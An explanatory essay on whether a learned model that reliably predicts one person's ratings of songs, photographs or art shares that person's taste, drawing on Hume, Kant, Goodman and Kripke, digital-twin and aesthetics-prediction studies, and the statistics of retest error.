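# Whether a person's taste can be told apart from a reliable learned imitation of it

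## What does it mean to imitate a person's taste reliably?

A personal model is a computer system that learns from one person's data to produce the judgments that person would give. Suppose Ana has rated 300 songs from one to five, in half-point steps, and a personal model has learned from her ratings. Before she hears a new song, the model predicts that she will give it 4.5. She listens, thinks it over and gives it 4.5. One match could be luck, but if the model keeps predicting her ratings of new songs correctly, it imitates her taste reliably, and it becomes hard to say what her taste has that the imitation lacks.

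Taste here means a lasting disposition to like, dislike and rank things such as songs, pictures or books. Eighteenth-century writers often compared it to the sense of flavour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) quotes Jean-Baptiste Dubos, who asked in 1719 whether anybody settles the geometrical principles of a ragout before deciding if it is good. Dubos thought people sense the merit of a poem in much the same way as they sense that a ragout is good. His opponents, critics known as *les géomètres*, wanted to bring the rigour of Descartes's physics to literature. A personal model is closer to their approach, since it reaches every judgement by calculation.

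### Taste, judgment, choice and prediction

Ana's taste is a disposition. A judgment of taste is a particular verdict that something is good, beautiful or to her liking, such as her rating of 4.5 for the new song. She shows a preference in choice when she plays one song instead of another. A prediction of a judgment is a claim about what she will say, which either her brother or her model could make.

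In ordinary life, a person's choices, judgments and taste usually go together, and people rarely separate them. But they can differ. Ana has played one song 200 times because its beat fits her running stride, though she rates it only 2. Anybody who saw only her play count would think it was her favourite. One evening, when she had a cold, she gave a ballad 3, and a week later she gave it 4.5. Her judgment changed, but her taste probably did not. She has never heard Georgian choral singing, so she has not judged it, but she may well be disposed to love it. A predicted judgment is also different from an actual one. The model predicted a 4.5 for the new song before Ana played it, and that prediction would exist even if she had never listened to the song and formed a judgment.

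Real data show similar gaps. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had declared with the stories they clicked on. For 77% of the readers, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests. But when the full lists were compared, on average only 23% of the categories on either list were on both. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns against treating a rating as a measure of one true degree of preference, because ratings also vary with the rater's mood, the wording of the question and the time since the experience.

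In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not followed him, and the entry itself treats a preference as a person's comparative evaluation of two things. On Samuelson's definition, Ana prefers the running song to the ballad, whatever she says. A defender could answer that she is choosing among songs to run to, which is a different set of options. That is a fair reply, but it requires knowing what she wanted the song for, and a log of plays does not include that.

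### Building and testing a personal model

Engineers can learn a person's taste mainly from the person's ratings, interview answers and behaviour. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, combined ratings and interviews. Thirty people each rated 300 photographs from one to five. A language model then interviewed each of them about the subjects they liked, the everyday scenes they found beautiful, and whether a picture had ever given them goosebumps. From the interview and the ratings, the language model wrote short descriptions of properties that might matter to that person, and scored every photograph on how well it fitted each description. A simple statistical model predicted the ratings from those scores. The language model then examined the photographs with the largest prediction errors and proposed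 new properties, and the cycle repeated. The final predictor combined the properties that were kept with the output of a neural network trained directly on the images.

An interview alone can also supply most of what is needed to imitate a person's taste. The essay *Taste Is Not a Moat* describes a home-made version in which a chatbot shows its user pairs of headlines or layouts and asks which is better and why. After 10 to 15 rounds, it writes a one-page summary of the user's taste for later use.

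Behaviour is the easiest source to collect, because nobody has to answer any questions. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) counted streams of at least 30 seconds as listening events, a threshold the music industry widely uses for payment, and labelled each one as positive or as a skip. *Yambda-5B* (2025), a dataset from the streaming service Yandex.Music, holds about 4.6 billion listens and 89 million likes, or roughly 52 listens for every like. But listens are doubtful evidence of taste, because nearly half of those in the dataset followed a recommendation from the service's own algorithm. A model trained on such a log learns partly from what an earlier model recommended.

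The test has to use items the model has not seen. A program that stored Ana's 300 song ratings would reproduce them all but could not predict her rating of a 301st song. A program that can make predictions might still fit accidents, such as the low ratings she gave on the evening she had a cold. Abe and colleagues therefore kept 45 of each person's 300 photographs out of the training and measured errors only on those. This guards against memorising, but they drew the 45 at random from the same 300, so the test can't cover kinds of photograph missing from that set. Similarly, if Ana's 300 songs include no jazz, the songs used to test her model include none either, and a good score on them is little evidence of how well the model would predict her rating of her first jazz record.

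How good does a score have to be? Perfection is the wrong standard, because Ana does not reproduce her own ratings perfectly. The natural yardstick is retest agreement: how closely her judgments match her own judgments of the same items some weeks later. Abe and colleagues collected it by having their participants rate the 45 photographs again after more than two weeks. Write *a* for Ana's first rating of a song, *b* for her second and *m* for the model's prediction. Then, over the songs in the test:

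- retest error = the average of |*b* − *a*|
- model error = the average of |*m* − *a*|

A personal model is a reliable imitation when its error on new items is about as small as the person's retest error.

A model can come closer to Ana's first ratings than her own second ratings do without understanding her better than she understands herself. Suppose that her taste stays constant and that each rating equals her settled liking plus a random slip. The difference between her two ratings then contains two slips, while a model that had learned her settled liking exactly would miss her first rating by only one. If the slips are independent, equally large and normally distributed, her retest error will be √2 (about 1.4) times the model's. Some of the retest error may also come from a real change in her taste during those weeks.

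### Whether one can tell, whether there is a difference, whether it matters

A friend of Ana's who sees two columns of 45 ratings, one from her and one from her model, may be unable to say which is hers. Ana and the model could still differ. Whether an observer can tell them apart, whether there is any difference to find, and whether the difference matters are three separate questions.

An observer's success depends on what they get to see. The friend saw only numbers, and would do better after talking with Ana about the songs for an hour. An observer can also succeed for trivial reasons. Abe and colleagues rounded their system's predictions to the nearest half point to compare them fairly with human ratings. Without the rounding, a 3.7 would have shown at once that the rating came from the machine.

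Whether Ana's taste differs from the model's depends on Ana and the model, not on what anyone can detect. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a large cask. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, though there would have been no proof of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the aesthetic recounts a similar case from the philosopher Arthur Danto. Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* look almost exactly like the cartons in which supermarkets received their Brillo pads, yet Warhol's boxes are art and the cartons are not. Danto concluded that a thing's look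 alone cannot make it an artwork. By analogy, the difference between Ana's 4.5 and the model's may lie in how each came about.

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) describes a behaviourist view that preferences are only a way of redescribing what people do. A behaviourist should say that a model matching Ana in everything she would ever do has her preferences. Dietrich and List defend the opposing view, mentalism, which holds that preferences are real states that explain behaviour, much as electrons explain what physicists observe. A mentalist can hold that two systems give the same ratings for different reasons. But even a behaviourist needs the model to match all of Ana's behaviour, and 45 ratings are a small sample of that.

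If a person's taste does differ from a reliable imitation of it, whether the difference matters depends on why someone wants the verdict. Ana's streaming service is trying to keep her listening, so a correct prediction of what she will like is as good as her own judgment. But a friend who asks Ana what she thinks of a song they wrote wants her to have heard it.

### Hume and Kant

Hume uses the wine story to support a larger claim, that some people judge better than others. He fairly stated the opposing view, that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so every feeling is right and disputes about taste are pointless. He answered it with examples, such as that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as the mountain of Tenerife. The better judge has delicacy, which is the wine tasters' ability to notice small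 ingredients, and above all has practice and has made comparisons. First impressions of any art are confused, and feeling becomes more exact as a person meets many works, returns to them and compares them. Such a judge also has good sense and is free from prejudice, and Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of judges like this. He still allowed for differences that nobody can blame, as when a reader prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. For Ana, this means that a good copy of her taste need not be a good judge of songs, because a model that accurately reproduces her 300 ratings will also reproduce her inexperience. Her taste at forty may also quite properly differ from the taste her model learned when she was twenty.

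In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant argues that to call a building beautiful is to judge it by the pleasure one takes in contemplating it, and that no rule or concept can force that verdict on anyone. A man who says that Canary wine is agreeable will accept the correction that it is agreeable *to him*. But Kant thinks it would be ridiculous to defend a concert as beautiful "for me", because whoever calls it beautiful demands the same delight from everybody else. The judge thinks that others *ought* to agree, even if they never have, whereas a personal model has only Ana's record to go on. Kant also separates the judgment that this rose is beautiful from the judgment that roses in general are. Only the first is purely aesthetic, while the second is a logical conclusion from many such judgments. The model's 4.5 looks much more like a general conclusion about roses applied to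 one more rose.

Kant uses "judgment of taste" more narrowly than we do in everyday speech, since he excludes mere liking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) keeps his two conditions, a basis in felt pleasure and a claim to be correct, but loosens the first. It allows that people sometimes judge by induction or on authority, because such judgments still depend indirectly on somebody's having felt something. A rating scale blurs the second condition. The model receives the same 4.5 from Ana whether she means that she enjoys a song or that it is a fine song and anyone who disagrees is missing something.

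### The dispute of 2026

These questions are now discussed outside universities because of an argument about jobs. As AI systems took over more of the work of writing code and text and making images, people in the technology industry began to describe taste as the part of the work that humans would keep. Nguyen (2026) collects examples in *Why We Like Things*. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in February that when anyone can make anything, what sets people apart is what they choose to make. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called taste "a new core skill". In late November, Moussa (2026), in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, was still asking whether taste is the last thing protecting people from replacement.

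The replies have been sharp. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already have judgments of taste built into them, from the literary criticism in their training text to the scores that human raters give their answers. *Taste Is Not a Moat* compares taste to an investor's edge, which has value only relative to a baseline, and the baseline keeps rising. Su (2026), in *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, expects the talk of taste to fade like the talk of "prompt engineering", the skill of wording requests to a chatbot, which commentators had recently called the profession of the future. The investor Will Manidis has a different complaint. In *Is taste the one thing AI can’t replace?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, he calls the whole idea a "fundamental demotion" of human agency because it leaves people to evaluate what machines have made.

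The idea that taste can be learned is old. Nguyen points out that a British parliamentary committee of 1835, worried that French manufacturers had better taste, prompted the founding of public design schools. Hume would have expected them to work. The newer claim is that a machine can learn taste, and the two sides often mean different things by the word. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, told the Times that taste in product design is about anticipating what people want. A model of the public could in principle do that without copying anyone in particular. The brand consultant Emily Segal told the same reporters that taste without personal idiosyncrasy is bad taste by definition. If Segal is right, a machine with generally good taste is no great threat to Ana. The greater threat is a machine that has learned her oddities, which is what a personal model is trained to do.

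## How closely can a model reproduce one person's taste?

The nearest real counterpart to Ana's model is Abe and colleagues' photograph predictor. It learned from 255 of a person's ratings and their answers to 35 interview questions. Its predictions of the person's ratings for 45 held-out photographs were off by an average of 0.549 points on a one-to-five scale. When participants rated those photographs again, their second ratings differed more from their first than the system's predictions did. Other people's predictions were the least accurate.

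Abe and colleagues plot the retest error and the human error on a chart without giving the numbers, but they do report how often the system won. Five other participants tried to predict each person's ratings, and the best of the five served as the benchmark. The system had a smaller error than this best human for 22 of the 30 participants, while the participants' own second ratings had a smaller error for only 14. The benchmark overstates how well a human would predict, since nobody could have known in advance which of the five would do best.

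Each human predictor saw the target person's 255 rated photographs and the language model's notes on the interview, wrote a summary of the person's tendencies, and had no time limit for the 45 predictions. Even so, they would have done better to give each photograph the average of the other 29 participants' ratings. Abe and colleagues think that the predictors' own taste interfered. For each photograph, they subtracted the target's rating from the prediction and from the predictor's own rating, and the two differences were positively correlated in every pairing of predictor and target but one. But because both differences subtract the target's rating, an unexpectedly low rating from the target raises both, even if the predictor ignored their own taste completely. The correlation therefore can't establish the explanation, though it may well be right.

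Most of the system's accuracy came from its image network, which first learned a large crowd's average ratings and then adjusted to the individual. The network alone had an error of 0.561, and adding the language model reduced this by only about 2%. The language model helped most with the photographs people loved, reducing the error by an average of 21% on the 59 ratings of 5. Abe and colleagues call the interview crucial because without it the system no longer beat the network by a statistically significant margin. But removing the interview raised the error by only 0.003, to 0.552, which is weak evidence that it was crucial.

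The sample was small and uniform. All 30 participants were in their twenties, and 25 were men. The interviews were in Japanese, and every picture was a photograph from one collection, PARA. The choice of photographs also made prediction easier. Earlier raters had given a third of the 300 low average scores, a third middling scores and a third high ones, so a system could predict ratings fairly well just by telling poor photographs from good ones. In the second session, participants predicted how five other people had rated the 45 photographs before rating the same photographs again themselves. Making those predictions first may have shifted their own ratings.

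### Why a model can beat the retest

Abe and colleagues suggest that an AI system may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self can. But when a person is retested, the difference between their two judgments includes random error from both, while a perfect model's error includes only the random error in the one judgment it predicts. Simple algebra gives the size of this advantage.

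Suppose again that Ana's liking for a song has a settled part, *s*, and that each rating adds an independent slip with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Her first rating is *a* = *s* + *e*₁ and her second is *b* = *s* + *e*₂. A model that has learned the settled part perfectly predicts *s*. Then:

- the model's average squared error = average of (*a* − *s*)² = average of *e*₁² = σ²
- the retest's average squared error = average of (*a* − *b*)² = average of (*e*₁ − *e*₂)² = 2σ²

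The retest's squared error is twice the model's because it reflects two independent slips, whose variances add, while the model's reflects only one. Abe and colleagues measured absolute errors, which also depend on the shape of the distribution. If the slips are normally distributed, the average absolute error is about 0.80 standard deviations. That is 0.80σ for the model and 1.13σ for the retest, a ratio of √2, where σ is the standard deviation of one slip.

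The model can beat the retest without being perfect. If its estimate of Ana's settled liking is off by an amount *d*, unrelated to her slips, its squared error is σ² plus the average of *d*². It beats the retest as long as the average of *d*² is smaller than σ². If the retest error were 0.60, a figure chosen only for illustration, and errors were normally distributed, a model that had everybody's settled likings exactly right would have an error of 0.42. A system with an error of 0.549 would beat the retest and still miss those settled likings by about 0.35 points on average.

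Ana could also do better than a single retest by rating every song on four later occasions and averaging the four ratings. Her squared error in reproducing the first rating would fall from 2σ² to 1.25σ², though it would be odd to say that averaging made her understand her taste better. The model's advantage over a single retest may come mostly from the same effect, since fitting hundreds of ratings averages out the slips in them.

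With yes-or-no judgments, a model can match a person's answers more often than she matches her own on a retest, even if it uses no information about particular songs. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of saying she likes a song from a certain playlist each time she hears one, whichever song it is and whatever she said last time. Over two hearings, she says yes twice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and no twice with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so she agrees with herself 82% of the time. A program that always guesses yes is right 90% of the time. More generally, if she says yes with probability *p*, which is more than half but less than one, the program's accuracy exceeds her rate of agreement with herself by (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*).

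This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that Ana's answers are independent. If she always disliked the same tenth of the songs, she would agree with herself every time, but always guessing that she likes a song would still be right only 90% of the time. A model would then still have something to learn about her taste.

### Accurate and lifelike imitations

The best predictor is too consistent to pass for the person. If Ana and her model each rate the same 45 songs twice, some of Ana's ratings will change while the model's stay the same. Her ratings will also be more spread out, because her slips push some of them up and others down. An engineer could hide these differences by adding random slips to the model's output, but the model would then predict Ana less accurately. If it predicts *s* plus an independent slip of the same size as hers, its squared error rises from σ² to 2σ²,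 which equals Ana's retest error. In the yes-or-no case, a copy that says yes at random nine times out of ten, as often as Ana does, is right 82% of the time, while a copy that always says yes is right 90% of the time.

An imitation can be reliable by being accurate, meaning its predictions fall as close as possible to what the person will say, or by being lifelike, meaning its judgments have the same spread and inconsistency as the person's. When judged against the person's own retest consistency, a perfectly lifelike copy scores the same as the person, and a perfectly accurate one scores higher. Ana's streaming service needs only accuracy. A market researcher who replaces 1,000 customers with 1,000 models needs lifelike ones, because the simulated public would otherwise be too uniform. A friend trying to tell Ana from an accurate copy might notice that it lacked her inconsistency.

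Adding random errors to the model's ratings would not make them match Ana's completely either. She gave the ballad a 3 because she had a cold that evening, and to reproduce ratings like that one, the model would need data on which evenings she had a cold.

People may judge closeness in yet another way. Abe and colleagues showed each participant ten predictors' rankings of nine photographs, without naming the predictors, and asked which ranking came closest to the participant's own. Every AI predictor scored above the human average. But the AI predictors ranked differently on this test than they did by measured error, perhaps because people looked mainly at a few photographs they cared about.

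### Attitudes, personality and money

Photographs are a narrow test. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate 1,052 American adults over a much wider range of answers. An AI voice interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours about their life and views. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money, and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on topics such as politics, religion and family. In the current version of the study, from November 2026, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, a prompt containing one person's material and told it to answer other questions as that person would.

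On 150 survey questions, random guessing would be right 35% of the time, and predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would be right 59.3% of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age and political leaning, did little better, at 60.4%. Simulations given the person's interview and other survey answers reached 72.8%. A smaller model reached 75.2% after further training (fine-tuning) on other participants' material and on those participants' answers to the same test questions. Two weeks later, the participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers.

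A model's score is more informative when measured up from the score of a program that answers identically for everybody. That program scored 20.2 percentage points below the retest. The simulations with interviews and surveys covered about two thirds of that distance, and fine-tuning raised the share to almost four fifths. Researchers often divide a model's score by the retest score instead, which gives 92% for the simulations with interviews and surveys, but also gives 75% for the program that answers identically for everybody. The models scored below the retest score of 79.5% on these questions, though they could in principle have exceeded it, since the playlist example shows that a good predictor can score higher than a person's agreement with themselves.

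The simulations did worse on the games. In one game, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with interviews and surveys missed the participants' choices by 0.29, while predicting the average choice for everybody would have missed by 0.28. The participants' retest error was 0.21. The personal material did not help, perhaps because, as Park and colleagues suggest, interviews capture how people see themselves better than how they act when money is at stake. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so the gain in accuracy did not come from imitating particular people.

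The simulated survey answers also varied too little, with a standard deviation 0.87 times that of the real answers. Park and colleagues count this as a distortion. It is one if the aim is a lifelike sample, but some narrowing is expected in accurate predictions, because a good predictor leaves out the random variation in a person's answers. If the correlation between first and second answers is *r*, the stable part of the answers has a standard deviation √*r* times that of the answers as a whole. On survey questions with ordered options, the participants' retest correlation was 0.76, and the square root of 0.76 is 0.87. The match is partly luck, since the simulations had not learned the stable part perfectly, but it shows that too little spread is not always a failure to predict.

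### Telling one person from another

A model can predict Ana's song ratings well without having learned anything that distinguishes her from Ben. Suppose Ana rates three songs 5, 3 and 2, and Ben rates them 4, 3 and 1. A model that predicts 4.5, 3 and 1.5 for everyone has a correlation of 0.98 with each person's ratings. But it predicts the same rating from both for the first song, so its predictions don't show that Ana likes that song more. A correlation across songs can be high when a model has learned only which songs are generally popular, whereas a correlation across people is high only when the model predicts how they differ.

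In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people with their digital twins, which are language models prompted to answer as a particular real person. Each twin was given its person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, the twins and the people they imitated gave answers on 164 outcomes, such as their attitude to algorithms in hiring or their willingness to share an article. The average correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones was only 0.20. For twins given only demographic facts, it was 0.145.

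The twins were only slightly more accurate than the language model with no information about the person. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the average error by the length of the answer scale and subtracting the result from one. Random answers already scored 0.629 on this measure. The model with no information scored 0.734 and the twins scored 0.748, so five hundred answers per person improved the score by 0.014.

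Two sets of predictions can also be equally accurate but differ in how well they correlate with people's actual answers. In an example from the paper, one person rates their feeling of lacking control at 2 out of 7, and another, with similar demographics, rates it at 4. Twins built on demographics might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins' predictions put the two people in the right order.

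Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same gap with several newer language models. Across 17 decision tasks, the correlations between one person's answers and their digital twin's were medium to large. Within a single task, the correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

Park and colleagues' simulations, which were given interviews and surveys, matched the real person's answers 73% of the time and those of a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues had found the reverse, with twins closer to the generic model than to the people they imitated. Better models may explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues' twins did not improve when they tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The questions also differed. Park and colleagues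 removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues invited people back for entirely new studies, often with new material. Predicting someone's reaction to a new song is more like Peng and colleagues' test.

### How much of the prediction comes from the crowd

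None of those questionnaires was about taste. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people had judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes, and also analysed a smaller set of ratings of smells. His model describes the items in the same way for everybody, then uses a few of a person's judgments to estimate how much weight that person gives to each aspect. In most of the datasets, 10 to 20 judgments were enough to predict a new person's other judgments better than the population average did, but the two photograph datasets needed 100.

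However, a model that does better than the average may do only slightly better. For facial attractiveness, using 20 of a person's ratings raised the correlation with their remaining ratings from 0.590 to 0.622. In a task where people arranged faces on a screen by how similar their personalities seemed, the model's predictions correlated at 0.338 with held-out arrangements. Two halves of the same person's arrangements correlated at 0.309, so here too a model beat a person's agreement with themselves. But the population average alone reached 0.295, so a model needs very little information about an individual to match someone this inconsistent.

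The model learned more from ratings of artworks. With 100 ratings, the correlation rose from 0.432 to 0.554, and to 0.575 when the model could also reverse the crowd's preferences. People differed mainly in how much they liked abstract as against figurative art, and 28% of the raters leaned the opposite way from the majority, so the average was wrong about which they preferred. Preferences varied continuously, with these raters at one end rather than in a separate group. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, the first gain, from 0.432 to 0.554, shrank to about a quarter of its size. A uniform group of participants, like the 30 people in their twenties studied by Abe and colleagues, may therefore make it hard to see how well a model handles taste that differs from the crowd's.

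*Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) shows how a model can learn much about a person's taste from a few ratings. It describes that taste by weights on features that general-purpose image models extract from pictures. A new person's weights start at the average for earlier raters, which amounts to the crowd's taste. Each rating then moves the weights towards the person's own, mostly in directions in which other people are already known to differ. Ten ratings can therefore help to choose among familiar tastes, though they are too few to build one from nothing.

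A version with a single number shows the pull towards the majority. Suppose that Ana has rated *n* abstract paintings, on average *x* points above the crowd. Let τ² be the variance between people in how far they depart from the crowd on such paintings, and σ² the variance of the slips in single ratings. If the departures and the slips are normally distributed, the best estimate of Ana's true departure is

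*x* × *n*τ² / (*n*τ² + σ²).

If σ² is four times τ², the fraction is one half after four ratings and nine tenths after 36. So if Ana has rated four abstract paintings two points above the crowd, the model predicts that she will rate the next one only one point above it. For most people, halving the difference reduces the error, because an average over four ratings contains a lot of luck. But someone who really does love abstract painting that much has to supply many ratings before the predictions fully reflect it.

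Jadhav and colleagues measured how much a person's own ratings added, on photographs from PARA and on artworks. Their score is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of a person's images matches the real order exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated.

| Whose ratings, of what | No ratings from the person | 10 ratings | 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test raters, photographs | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.676 |
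| The 50 raters least like the crowd, photographs | 0.457 | 0.473 | 0.524 |
| All test raters, artworks | 0.421 | 0.532 | 0.627 |

With photographs, the model scored 0.640 before it was given any of the person's ratings. Ten ratings added almost nothing, and a hundred added a little. Without the crowd's ratings to start from, the score after ten of the person's ratings was only 0.325. Replacing a person's 100 ratings with the crowd's average ratings of the same photographs lowered the score by 0.038, so the personal part is small but real. Abe and colleagues used photographs from the same collection and a network that also began with the crowd's average, so much of what their system predicted so well was probably taste that the participants shared with everybody else.

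### Twins that can talk but not judge

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how much people like each other in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* This stretches the idea of taste but calls for the same kind of personal judgment. They used recordings of video calls between strangers, who had afterwards rated how much they liked each other on a scale from one to seven. They built a twin of each of 710 people from that person's other calls, had the twins of each pair hold a first conversation, and compared the outcome with what the two real people had said after theirs.

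When a language model rated the liking in the twins' simulated conversations, its ratings had a correlation of 0.277 with the real pairs' liking. When it rated the real conversations instead, the correlation was 0.321, which was not significantly higher.

Individual twins' verdicts were much weaker. When one person in a pair had liked the other more, the twins' ratings identified that person in only 53–54% of pairs, which Ye and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. The twins also rated more harshly than people did, averaging about 4.4 compared with 6.0. Adding the owner's average past rating to the prompt raised the twins' average to 5.7, but the twins then anchored on that past average. When the prompt gave somebody else's past average instead, the correlation with the owner's real ratings fell to almost zero. Making the twins talk more like their owners did not help, and it lowered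 accuracy in a second, exploratory round.

Ye and colleagues got better results by fitting a small statistical model to real judgments from other calls. The model learned how to combine a twin's answers to seven questions about the conversation with the owner's personality scores and past ratings. This improved predictions of how much a pair would like each other, but not of who liked whom more. Those predictions still came from the owners' rating histories, which mostly show whether someone rates generously when there are only one to three past ratings per person. Ye and colleagues say that learning an owner's taste, as opposed to their leniency, will take more than this.

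The same distinction applies to Abe and colleagues' measure of success. Suppose a model learns only that Ana's ratings average 3.8 while most people's average 3.1. Adding 0.7 to every prediction for her will probably reduce its absolute error a good deal, though it has learned nothing about which songs she prefers. Rank correlation along a person's row ignores such shifts, so the table above is a better guide to how much of an individual's taste the models had learned.

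### Where imitation is reliable

For photographs like those in the PARA collection, a personal model can already be a reliable imitation, in the sense of being accurate, at least for young adults who have supplied a few hundred ratings. This is also where its success is least impressive, because most of the accuracy comes from a model of the crowd. Where people agree even more closely, a personal model adds almost nothing. In one of Higashi's face datasets, 60 people rated 5,500 faces so similarly that knowing who was rating did not improve the predictions. Higashi also found no detectable improvement for the pleasantness of smells, but that sample had only 55 people and the model's description of the smells was weak, so the result may reflect poor data more than any limit on prediction.

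Artworks are a better test of individual taste. A hundred ratings make a large difference for artworks, but neither Higashi nor Jadhav and colleagues compared the predictions with the same people's ratings of the same artworks some weeks later, so their results don't show whether the imitation is reliable by that standard. Peng and colleagues' twins had lower correlations across people on questions that asked for a positive or negative evaluation, which is a bad sign for imitating taste because every judgment of taste is an evaluation.

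Models imitate unusual tastes least accurately. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that their method works least well for people unlike any earlier rater. Even with 100 ratings from each of the 50 most unusual raters of photographs, it scored lower for them than it did for the average rater with no ratings. If taste requires idiosyncrasy, as the brand consultant Emily Segal holds, today's models are best at imitating people with the least taste.

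The evidence for lifelike imitation is weaker. Park and colleagues' simulations came closer to the real spread of answers when they had more personal material, but they remained too uniform. The photograph predictor is accurate because its answers are steady, but that same steadiness would allow anyone who asked it the same question twice to recognize it as an imitation.

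## If the judgments match, is it the same taste?

However well a personal model fits Ana's 300 ratings, other tastes fit them equally well. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the general problem by inventing a colour word, "grue". *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines a thing as grue if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. If someone has examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green, those emeralds are all grue too. They expect the next emerald to be green, but the grue pattern fits the same thousand stones and predicts a blue one.

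In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke built a similar case about arithmetic from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 and who now answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit quus, so the sceptic says they should answer 5 if they want to go on as before. If the person replies that they learned a general rule for adding, the sceptic can give the words of that rule an equally odd meaning.

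### Two tastes that fit the same 300 songs

None of Ana's 300 songs is jazz, so her ratings might follow either a rule that rewards good tunes or a quus-like rule that does the same except for jazz, which it always rates 1. Goodman's answer to such rival rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics*, was that nothing in principle favours "green" over "grue", and that people apply "green" to new cases because the habit is entrenched. Most people would dismiss the jazz exception as silly out of the same habit.

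But the problem doesn't depend on silly rules. Suppose that all 300 songs have singing, and that the songs with the strongest tunes happen to be the ones with the most prominent singing. Two simple rules could then give identical ratings throughout:

- Tune rule: the stronger the tune, the higher the rating.
- Voice rule: the more prominent the singing, the higher the rating.

The next record is a saxophone ballad with a strong tune and no singing. The tune rule predicts that Ana will give it 4.5, and the voice rule predicts that she will give it 1. Both rules are short and use ordinary words, so neither habit nor simplicity helps to choose between them. One personal model could learn the tune rule from Ana's ratings while another learned the voice rule. Both would match her past ratings equally well, but at most one of them could have her taste.

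Playing the saxophone record to Ana would decide between these two rules, though other rivals would remain. So far this only limits what an observer can know. Kripke's sceptic goes further. He lets the person know everything about their own past and mind, then argues that nothing there makes it true that they meant plus. For taste, an obvious candidate for the missing fact is what Ana would say if she heard the record. Kripke rejects the corresponding answer for arithmetic. People's dispositions don't cover every sum, because some numbers are too large for anyone to add. A disposition also concerns what someone will answer, while the meaning of "plus" seems to settle what they ought to answer. According to the notes *rule following*, if the disposition fixed the rule, nobody could ever make a mistake.

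These objections are weaker when applied to taste. "Plus" needs an answer for every pair of numbers, but a taste can have gaps. Ana has no disposition to rate a song that lasts 200 years, and nobody thinks her taste must settle how good it is. If she simply enjoys the saxophone record, there is no correct answer for her to get wrong. She can be mistaken if she means that a song is good, and not merely that she likes it. Some mistakes may be possible even when she is only reporting what she likes, since the 3 she gave the ballad when she had a cold looks like a slip. But calling it a slip assumes something about which of her responses express her taste.

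### What choices leave open about likings

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how much depends on assumptions of this kind. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including habits and errors. If *R* is the reward function, *p* is the planner and π is the complete behaviour, an explanation fits when *p*(*R*) = π.

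Suppose that Ana's streaming service only ever shows her two songs, a ballad and a dance track, and that she always plays whichever is at the top of the list. An observer who knows this can predict her perfectly. At least four explanations fit:

| What Ana likes | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Whichever song is at the top | She plays the song she likes more |
| Whichever song is at the bottom | She plays the song she likes less |
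| Both songs equally | She plays the top song, whatever she likes |
| The ballad, slightly more | She plays the top song unless she likes the other much more |

The fourth explanation works if, for example, the ballad has a value of 0.6, the dance track has a value of 0.4, and she plays the bottom song only if its value is higher by more than 0.5. The explanations predict the same plays but imply different choices for a service trying to please her. It should play the ballad if she slightly prefers it, and the bottom song if she is perversely playing what she likes less.

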